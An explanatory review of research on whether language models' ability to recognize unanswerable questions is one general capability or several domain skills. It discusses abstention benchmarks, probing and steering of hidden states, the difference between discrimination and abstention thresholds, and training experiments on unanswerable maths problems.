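# Is recognizing insufficient information one general capability or many domain skills?

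## What it means to recognize that information is missing

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of the questions people ask them are *unanswerable*, meaning that the model cannot answer them correctly from the information it has. The right response is to say so, but the model often fills the gap with an assumption or an invented fact.

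Developers can train a model to decline more often, but only with a limited set of example questions, so its behaviour on other topics depends on how well the training generalizes. A model that has learned to notice a missing number in a maths problem might also notice a missing body weight in a question about a drug dose, or it might have learned something that applies only to maths problems. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on when models decline to answer, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask whether declining can be a "meta-capability" that extends beyond particular tasks and domains.

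### Five ways for information to be missing

The reason a question is unanswerable is its *ground*. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) separates three grounds: the question leaves out necessary information, the passage supplied with the question leaves it out, or nobody knows the answer. A false premise is a fourth ground.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows what happens when a maths problem is missing a quantity. In the original problem, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 and 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered problem doesn't say that the integers begin with 1, so 7, 21, 37 and 40 are all possible answers. One model assumed that eighteen integers had been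 written and answered 37.

In reading comprehension, information is missing when the passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. For example, a question might ask for a bridge's architect when the passage gives only its length and opening date. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that were deliberately similar to answerable ones. The resulting dataset, SQuAD 2.0, is still a standard test.

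Nobody can settle the question "Did we invent math or discover it?" Kamiński and colleagues take it from SelfAware, a collection introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Its makers gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, had three annotators judge each one independently, and kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

The question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" has a different fault, because it falsely assumes that some leopards have wings. It comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tests of whether models decline to answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), which labels questions by the source of the uncertainty, separates such questions from true unknowns because the question itself is wrong and no future discovery will answer it.

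Finally, a model may never have learned the fact. If someone asks who won an election held after the model's training text ends, the question is well formed and its answer is easy to find, but the model doesn't have it. Wen and colleagues list several test sets built around such gaps, including one on elections held in 2023 and one on obscure people and things that training text seldom mentions.

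### Subject and ground

A question's *subject* is what it is about, such as mathematics, history or medicine. Subject and ground vary independently. The blackboard puzzle and the question of whether we invented mathematics share a subject, but the first lacks a quantity and the second has no known answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, the owner of a dog prescribed 5 mg of Prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her, but leaves out the dog's weight. The subject is medicine, but the ground is the same as in the blackboard puzzle.

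When researchers report that a skill carries over "to another domain", they may have changed the subject, the ground, or both. *Transfer* here means performance on a subject or a ground that researchers did not use in training, and a claim of transfer needs to specify which. The two are hard to separate with the available datasets. Kamiński and colleagues, for instance, use two datasets for each of their three grounds, but both datasets in which the question omits information consist of maths problems. Comparing those with SelfAware changes both subject and ground, so a failure to transfer could come from either.

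There is some reason to expect the ground to matter more, because each one requires a different computation. To find the gap in the blackboard puzzle, a model has to work out which quantities the solution needs and see that one is free to vary. For the bridge question, it has to search a text. For the winged leopards, it has to check a claim against what it has learned about animals, and for the late election, it needs some trace of what its memory does and does not contain. But each of these computations could end by comparing what an answer requires with what is available, and a model might use one internal signal for the result. Kamiński and colleagues caution that although every ground calls for the same behaviour, this does not guarantee a shared internal representation.

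### Recognition, abstention and confidence

*Recognition* means that a model internally registers the missing information, whether or not its response shows it. *Abstention* means declining to answer because information or knowledge is insufficient. Either can occur without the other. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything abstains on every unanswerable question without recognizing that information is missing. It also commits *false abstention*, which is declining to answer a question that has an answer. Conversely, Kirichenko and colleagues saw models write out their uncertainty while reasoning and then give a definite final answer. Wen and colleagues also count refusing a dangerous request as abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety refusals, and this narrower usage is the relevant one for missing information.

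Confidence is something else again. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. But confidence concerns a particular answer, and it can be low for a long multiplication that is perfectly answerable and high for the answer 37 to the altered puzzle. Wen and colleagues therefore give the two quantities separate symbols. Leaving aside their third condition, which concerns human values, their rule is to abstain on a question x with a proposed answer y if

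a(x) < θₐ or c(x, y) < θ_c

where a is how answerable the question is, c is the model's confidence in its answer, and the two θs are cut-offs that a designer chooses. An unanswerable question should fail the test on a, and a fact the model never learned should fail the test on c.

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two imaginary models. One always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The other reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is higher than its accuracy of 80%, but a user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*,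 give a more extreme example, in which a respondent has terrible calibration but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, by giving 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one.

How informative a model's confidence is about whether its answer is correct also depends on the subject. Cacioli tested four small models on trivia questions, and in all four, confidence was least informative in science and technology. This is a reason to test each subject separately, but it is weak evidence for separate skills, because a single monitoring ability could have poorer information to draw on in some subjects.

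### Looking inside a model, and training it

A model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word position, called the *hidden state*. The last word of the prompt is a natural place to look for recognition, because by then the model has processed the whole question but has not started to reply. Kamiński and colleagues measure the hidden state there.

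A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Researchers collect the hidden states for a few hundred questions already labelled answerable or unanswerable. They fit one weight to each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones, then test the probe on questions not used in the fitting. A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains information about answerability in a simple form, but not that the model uses this information. It may not even show recognition. If all the unanswerable questions are philosophical and all the answerable ones are trivia, a probe that detects philosophical wording will do very well. Researchers guard against this with *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of nearly identical questions, one answerable and one made unanswerable by a small edit, like the two versions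 of the blackboard puzzle.

A *direction* is a line in the space of hidden states along which a property varies. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages:

v = (mean hidden state, unanswerable) − (mean hidden state, answerable)

If maths problems and reading passages give directions that point nearly the same way, one signal may serve both. *Steering* tests whether a direction v affects behaviour. While the model runs, researchers add αv to its hidden state h, where α sets the strength, and check whether the model declines to answer more often. Subtracting αv should make it decline less often. Researchers use a random direction of the same size as a control, since any large change to the hidden state can disrupt a model's behaviour.

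Two kinds of training come up repeatedly. In *supervised fine-tuning*, researchers show an existing model questions paired with the responses they want and adjust its weights to make those responses more likely. To teach abstention, they can collect questions the model gets wrong and replace its answers with "I don't know", a method Wen and colleagues describe. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. Shi and colleagues give a score of 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else.

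A rule like this sets a cut-off for declining. Suppose the model judges that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and would solve it with probability q if it were answerable. Answering then scores (1 − u)q on average and declining scores u, so declining is better once u exceeds q/(1 + q). For easy problems, where q is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.47. For hard ones, where q is 0.2, it is 0.17, so the model does best by declining on fairly slight suspicion. If the training set contains only answerable problems, declining never scores. Training can therefore change how readily a model declines without changing how well it distinguishes answerable from unanswerable problems.

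### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a model or a probe scores each question, with higher scores when information seems to be missing, and abstains when the score passes a *threshold*. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates unanswerable from answerable questions, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

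Suppose the scores in domain A follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for answerable questions and on 2 for unanswerable ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. The difference between two such scores averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In domain B every score is lower by 2, so the centres are −2 and 0. They are still 2 apart, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But a threshold of 1 catches 84% of the unanswerable questions in A and only 16% in B. The scores separate the two kinds of question equally well in both domains, but the threshold is too high for B. Users of real detectors can have the same problem when they apply a threshold chosen on one dataset to another.

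The reverse error, mistaking a lower threshold for transfer, is easier to miss. If training only lowers the threshold from 1 to −1, abstention on unanswerable questions in B rises from 16% to 84%, and a researcher who tested only those questions would report excellent transfer. The same rise would occur in a domain C where scores for both kinds of question are centred on 0 and the score can't distinguish between them.

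| Domain | Threshold | Abstention on unanswerable questions | False abstention on answerable questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| A | −1 | 99.9% | 84% | 0.92 |
| B | 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| B | −1 | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| C | 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.50 |
| C | −1 | 84% | 84% | 0.50 |

In C, the column for answerable questions shows that false abstention rises along with correct abstention, which indicates that the model has lowered its threshold for abstaining. The lower threshold happens to work better in B, so users there benefit even though the model is no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

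*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a steering direction for abstention that was built entirely from question-answering tests, then added while models responded to new sets of 50 prompts each. On subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about fast-changing facts, where abstention is appropriate, the direction raised the abstention rate from 0.00–0.44 to 0.88–0.98. Random directions raised it far less. But the rate also rose on casual conversational openers, from 0.08–0.14 to 0.64–0.90. One steered model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction seems to control a general readiness to withhold a response, though the results on the first three kinds of question alone could be mistaken for an ability to recognize missing information in new kinds of question.

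Thresholds also move with smaller changes than training or steering, such as a warning in the prompt. Servajean and Servajean had three models choose between two possible answers, and in some runs the prompt warned that one of them carried a high risk. All three models shifted their choices in line with the warning.

### The same question in people

Psychologists call the monitoring of one's own thinking *metacognition*, and they have long argued over whether it is one ability or several. They distinguish *bias*, a person's overall tendency to report high or low confidence, from *sensitivity*, which is how well that confidence separates the person's right answers from the wrong ones. Bias corresponds to the threshold and sensitivity to discrimination. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four tasks of 40 trials each: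 remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and a working-memory exercise with letters and digits. After each choice between two answers, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Confidence tracks accuracy more closely when a task is easy, so the team corrected sensitivity for performance on each task. The corrected scores correlated at 0.28 to 0.69 between pairs of tasks, and five of the six correlations were credibly above zero. The team interpreted this shared variance, between 7% and 48%, as a mixture of general and task-specific processes. The result depends on a statistical model that pools information across participants. When the team estimated each person separately, only two correlations remained significant.

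Measuring bias and sensitivity together would have obscured how differently they generalize across tasks. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, people's overall level of confidence correlated at 0.52 across two tasks, but their corrected sensitivity correlated at only 0.09. Some of that difference may be noise, because sensitivity is hard to measure reliably. Later studies point to a partly general ability. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, found up to 15–20% shared variance across perception, memory and general knowledge, although the weakest correlation was between two matched general-knowledge subjects, nutrition and economics. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, an analysis of ten tasks, supports a weak general ability with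 one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. These studies compare people with one another, whereas experiments on models mostly test whether a change made in one place shows up elsewhere in the same model. The percentages therefore don't apply to models, but bias and sensitivity still need to be measured separately.

### Four hypotheses

Researchers also disagree about language models. Wen and colleagues note that the developers of R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method, argue that learning to decline is independent of the task, while another team found that such training does not transfer easily across domains and models. There are at least four possible accounts of what a model learns, and they predict different results.

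The simplest possibility is that a model has *one capability*, a single signal for missing information that works across subjects and across the reasons a question can't be answered. At the other extreme, it has *separate skills*, each learned from its own kind of example. A third possibility, between these two, is a *shared component plus specific ones*, which is roughly what psychologists find in people. The last is *separate recognition with a shared decision to withhold*. The model would detect a missing quantity and a false premise in unrelated ways, but the same later step would use either detection to determine whether it answers.

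| Hypothesis | Training on one subject or ground | A probe trained on one subject or ground | Steering with a direction from one subject or ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability | Discrimination improves everywhere | AUROC stays high elsewhere, though the threshold may need resetting | Raises or lowers abstention everywhere |
| Separate skills | Discrimination improves only where trained | AUROC falls to about 0.5 elsewhere | Little effect elsewhere |
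| Shared component plus specific ones | Smaller improvement elsewhere | AUROC above 0.5 elsewhere but below its original level | Partial effect elsewhere |
| Separate recognition, shared decision to withhold | Abstention can rise everywhere, discrimination only where trained | Probes for missing information fail elsewhere, probes for the decision succeed | A recognition direction works only where it came from, a withholding direction works everywhere |

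No single column is enough to answer the question. The steering result with small talk fits a shared decision to withhold, but if recognition were one capability, we would also expect a single direction to raise abstention everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test whether recognition itself transfers, and the position of the probe matters for that test. A probe that reads a late layer may detect the decision to withhold, so it could transfer well between grounds for withholding that the model recognizes in unrelated ways.

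Probe results can mislead in other ways. A probe may fail on a new type of unanswerable question because the model stores the same information in a different layer or along a different direction, which would make one capability look like two. It may succeed because the unanswerable questions in both datasets are worded similarly. Training experiments avoid some of these problems because they test what the model does, but their results again depend on the threshold for abstaining. A rise in abstention on a new subject is evidence of a transferred skill only if false abstention on answerable questions from that subject stays low, or if the researchers report a threshold-independent measure such as AUROC.

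Recognizing insufficient information could also be one capability across subjects but several across the reasons a question can't be answered. A model might have one capability for noticing missing quantities, which works in both mathematics and medicine, and an unrelated one for noticing false premises. Training it on maths problems altered to leave out a quantity would then help it with the question about the dog's Prednisone but not with the one about winged leopards.

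## How abstention varies across kinds of unanswerable question

AbstentionBench is the broadest available test of whether models abstain on different kinds of unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues built it in 2025 from 16 existing datasets and four sets of maths and science questions, and ran 20 models on it. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Five of its six dataset categories correspond roughly to the grounds described above, and the sixth covers subjective questions, whose answers depend on a point of view.

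For three of the maths and science sets, the team took problems that state facts before asking a question and deleted those facts. One of the resulting problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or the speed of its foot.

The main score is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. *Precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, and it falls when a model declines answerable questions. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response counts as abstention, and its judgments matched human ones on 88% of a sample. The criteria depend on the category of question, so a response can count if it corrects a false premise or offers several viewpoints on a subjective question. The judge also sees the label that says whether the model should have abstained,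 which may bias borderline judgments towards the label and raise both scores.

### Scores in 2025

Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 0.71, followed by GPT-4o at 0.69. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the usual error was to answer when no answer was possible. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the team had removed all information about the patient. Kirichenko and colleagues give exact recall by category for one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

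| Category | Example from the benchmark | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The current audience score of a TV series' latest season | 0.95 |
| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named | 0.82 |
| Answer unknown | The host of the 2050 Olympics | 0.79 |
| Subjective | The most innovative living inventor | 0.73 |
| Underspecified context | A university's February event, when the passage mentions none | 0.69 |
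| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 0.53 |

The same model's recall also varied by subject when the questions were unanswerable for the same reason. It was 0.91 on school maths problems, 0.70 on harder maths, 0.53 on graduate-level science and 0.38 on history. However, the school maths problems are open-ended, while the harder maths and science questions list possible answers, which may make a model more likely to pick one.

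Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.66 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Later results are mixed. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), larger reasoning models tended to abstain better. But *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models that plan a robot's actions, found little difference among three sizes of GPT-5.4.

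Instructing models to abstain helped more than making them larger. The team added a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, telling models to reply "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions. Recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The models could evidently detect some of the gaps that they had not been flagging, although the team doubts that a prompt can fix the underlying problem.

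The benchmark's best-known result concerns *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, by which they mean 24 percentage points across two models. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 between Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version, a relative loss of 30%, and from 0.71 to 0.43 between Qwen 2.5 32B and a reasoning model called s1.1, a relative loss of 39%. Recall fell even in maths and science, where the training is meant to improve performance. On the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing, tried several lengths, and then gave one of the listed answers anyway.

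OpenAI's o1 did better, averaging 0.66, close to GPT-4o. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and in two versions the reinforcement learning stage lowered recall by only 0.01 and 0.02. Shi and colleagues found a much larger fall after reinforcement learning on maths. Longer reasoning can also reduce abstention without further training. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in s1.1 on some datasets, and *The Yes-Man Syndrome* reports it in GPT-5.4. The title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) states the converse.

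### Scores in 2026

*TIAR* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to abstain, also uses AbstentionBench. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists this method alongside three commercial models on its page for unanswerable maths word problems, *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*. Other pages cover stale facts, false premises, unknown answers, questions that invite stereotyping and controversial questions. The table gives recall as a percentage.

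| Dataset | Category | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns | Answer unknown | 95.7 | 100 | 82.6 |
| KUQ, controversial | Subjective | 92.9 | 85.7 | 100 |
| BBQ, stereotypes | Underspecified context | 84.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| UMWP, maths | Underspecified context | 67.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| QAQA | False premise | 59.3 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| FreshQA | Stale | 35.7 | 73.2 | 19.6 |

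All three models solved at least 95% of the answerable maths problems but failed to abstain on about a third of the unanswerable ones. They did much better on BBQ, where a typical question is which of two students wants to study science, with nothing in the text to settle it. Both datasets are in the same category of the benchmark, so the difference comes from the subject or the style of question.

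Most of the differences between models are less certain. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so Gemini's lead over Claude on controversial questions is about two questions. Their difference on FreshQA is too large to be due to chance, but the labels may be out of date. In the original benchmark, a FreshQA question counted as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024, and a model trained on later text may know the new answer.

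Abstention is similarly uneven on other tasks. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that referred to a missing object but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Among newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall and hallucination, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, despite its lower overall score.

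### What uneven scores prove

Uneven scores are weak evidence for separate skills, because a model with a single capability would still detect some kinds of missing information less reliably than others. People's performance is also uneven. In an experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning*, participants were better at identifying answerable maths problems than unanswerable ones, but showed no credible difference between the two on common-sense questions.

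Small changes in presentation also affect how often models abstain correctly, even when the subject and the reason a question is unanswerable stay the same. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that look up documents before answering, and begins each question with a short scenario about a player. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases in all ten models retested. The models attempted answerable questions about as often as before.

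Changes during training are more informative than a single set of scores, because the questions stay the same. The early stages of Tülu's training improved abstention in most of AbstentionBench's categories but reduced it for underspecified context. If training had only lowered the threshold for abstaining, abstention would have risen in every category. The training data included examples from CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies AbstentionBench with false-premise, unknown-answer and subjective questions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few prompts with underspecified context. This is consistent with separate skills, each learned from its own kind of example. But the model could also have kept a general ability to recognize missing information and learned not to act on it when a passage or problem was incomplete.

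### Do models that do well in one category do well in others?

Comparing models with one another avoids the problem that some categories are harder than others. If recognizing missing information is one capability, models that are better at it should do better in every category, including the hard ones. Psychologists use the same reasoning when they correlate people's scores across tasks.

Kirichenko and colleagues don't report this test. They correlate recall with accuracy on answerable questions, and that relationship varies by dataset. More accurate models abstained more often on school maths problems with missing information but less often on questions about stale facts. A public table of their results covers 23 models and 31 subsets of questions, with 88% of the cells filled, but apparently no one has published a factor analysis of it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still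 treats whether models' self-monitoring is general as an open question.

The closest substitute is *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models as *agents* that could act through software tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should stop or ask. The eight categories include a missing parameter, an ambiguous request, conflicting evidence and a tool that fails. *AgentAbstain* reports how often each model abstained correctly in each category, counting only pairs in which the model also completed the ordinary task.

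The paper doesn't report correlations between pairs of categories, but those published rates can be used to calculate all 28. They average 0.38 and range from −0.15 to 0.69. All but two are positive, and 12 are individually significant at the 5% level. The average is 0.37 under a stricter score that counts a pair of tasks only if the decisions on both are right. Always abstaining scores zero on this measure and random decisions score at most 25%, so a general reluctance to act is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The three categories that the team classes as gaps in information (missing parameters, ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence) are no more closely related than the rest, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34.

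These results look most like a shared component plus specific ones, but the correlations may understate or overstate how much the skills share. Each rate comes from at most 39 pairs, which each model attempted once. A rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of at least 8 points, and noise of this size pulls correlations towards zero. But separate skills can also correlate, because developers with more data and better training methods may improve all of them together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten ordinary benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of the agents' abstention rates, the first component explains about 49% of the variation, so abstention seems less unified than general performance, though noise may account for some of the difference.

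General performance doesn't explain the agents' correlations very well either. Liu and colleagues found that models completed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the others. Within a model, success on one task of a pair was slightly negatively correlated with success on the other (−0.10 on average).

A related test suggests that the abilities are more specific. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models whether to keep or withdraw each answer they had just given. Twelve of them behaved differently across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, withdrew wrong answers 8 percentage points more often than right ones on one task and 93 points more often on another. But Cacioli ran each test only once, and noticing that an answer is wrong may differ from noticing that a question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*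 (2026) found that these two abilities require different signals in five small and medium-sized models.

### When the prompt creates the abstention

Models can also appear to have a general ability to recognize missing information because the test encourages them to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. The team then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often, with no rate changing by more than 6.2 points. In one response, a model wrote that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty.

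The models could have solved some of the problems they declined. When the team removed the extra option and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and k is the share it knows, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

so k is 0.32. By this estimate, the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems on which they had abstained.

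Ling and colleagues conclude that models may imitate the surface pattern of abstention. The random words are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a third option after "true" and "false" could reasonably mean "neither", whatever its name. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and the 66% is lower than their usual accuracy, so they were partly responding to difficulty. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems where it was the correct label. If the scores behind these choices followed bell curves of equal width, rates of 85.1% and 34.5% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.85. The models distinguished the two kinds of problem fairly well, but their threshold for abstaining was low.

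Adding an "I don't know" option to tests in logic, history and medicine may raise abstention in all three merely because the option is there. Like anything that lowers the threshold for abstaining, this can look like a general skill unless the researcher also tests answerable questions. An example in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. The models' earlier answers to those questions were nearly as good as the rest, so the new abstentions were not detectably concentrated on questions the models had answered poorly.

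The extra option can also create a false difference between subjects. Ling and colleagues added it to multiple-choice questions that already had four options. The models chose it at most 2.5% of the time in medicine and 7.4% in a set of logic questions, even though many of the logic questions were hard for them. Comparing the medical questions only with the true-or-false problems could therefore make it look as if the models had learned to abstain in logic but not in medicine.

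Correlations between categories can mislead for the same reason. If one model declines 10% of all questions and another declines 60%, the second will have higher recall in every category, even if neither can recognize a missing fact. Real models differ by this much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and found abstention rates from 0% to 63% when the correct answer was among the options. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant in two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra's rate rose from 63.0% to 74.1%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59 under the same bell-curve assumption. Some of its abstentions may have been sensible, since it may not have known the answers. But it would rank first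 of the eight models on recall alone, even though it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions only slightly better than guessing.

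## Two training experiments with opposite results

Scores from finished models can't show whether caution learned on one subject carries over to others, because outsiders rarely know what the training included. Researchers can test this directly by teaching a model to abstain on one kind of question and then trying it on another. Two teams tried this and got opposite results. One trained models on unanswerable maths problems and found that they also declined to answer unanswerable factual questions. The other trained models on questions about dates and concluded that abstention is hard to carry over to other tasks.

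Earlier work on facts a model hasn't learned had already produced both views. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had models answer a set of training questions, then fine-tuned them to add "I am sure" to the answers they had got right and "I am unsure" to the rest. They called the result a "meta-skill". On topics left out of training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons on a score that rises when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The differences ranged from a 13-point lead for a 13-billion-parameter model to a 3-point deficit for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) was more sceptical. Most of the 11 existing methods it evaluated needed a separate set of examples for training or tuning, which could tie them to the domains in that set. The team proposed having several models challenge one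 another's answers instead.

### Training on unanswerable maths problems

The blackboard puzzle with the missing starting number comes from a collection called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). To build it, Shi and colleagues started with 40,307 problems, mostly from competitions, and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make them unanswerable with one of five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
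|---|---|
| Delete key information | Sponsors pay a runner by the kilometre, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race |
| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20 |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Three people share some marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has |
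| Delete the question | A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?" |

The edits make problems unanswerable in more than one way. The race problem lacks a quantity, while the soda machine problem is closer to having a false premise. o3-mini chose the edit that suited each problem and could leave a problem unchanged if none did. Two members of the team checked a sample and judged that 87% of o3-mini's edits had worked, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, so about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may have been faulty.

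The team then trained four models with reinforcement learning, using the all-or-nothing reward described earlier and replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. They added an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on answerable problems only. Each cell below gives the result of training without unanswerable problems, then with them.

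| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstention on unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| SUM test set, maths | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| UMWP, maths | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
| SelfAware, factual | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| **Accuracy on answerable questions** | | | | |
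| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| AMC23 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on maths problems without declining everything. Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems in UMWP but solved 88% of the problems in GSM8K, so it can't have declined more than 12% of GSM8K. If the two sets are otherwise comparable and the model's scores on each follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of at least 0.93.

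The loss in accuracy was small, and abstention may not have caused the largest drops. On AMC23, accuracy averaged over eight runs fell from 0.55 to 0.47, but the benchmark has only 40 problems, so the drop is about three problems. The 1.5B model lost more, 10 points, although it almost never declined a maths problem.

The models abstained more often when the training mix contained more unanswerable problems. A 1% share changed little. The 1.5B model's average abstention rate on the unanswerable tests reached about 0.9 only at 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 0.45, down from 0.55 with no unanswerable problems in the mix.

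### What the factual questions can show

Shi and colleagues take the SelfAware results as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge and had not just picked up surface-level tricks. If they are right, the skill carried over to a new subject and to a new kind of unanswerable question, one whose answer nobody knows.

But Shi and colleagues never measured false abstention on factual questions. SelfAware also has 2,337 answerable questions, which its makers chose for their similarity to the unanswerable ones (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026, *Abstain-R1*). Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions, and all five of their answerable tests consist of maths or science problems. A lower threshold for abstaining therefore explains the result just as well as transferred recognition does.

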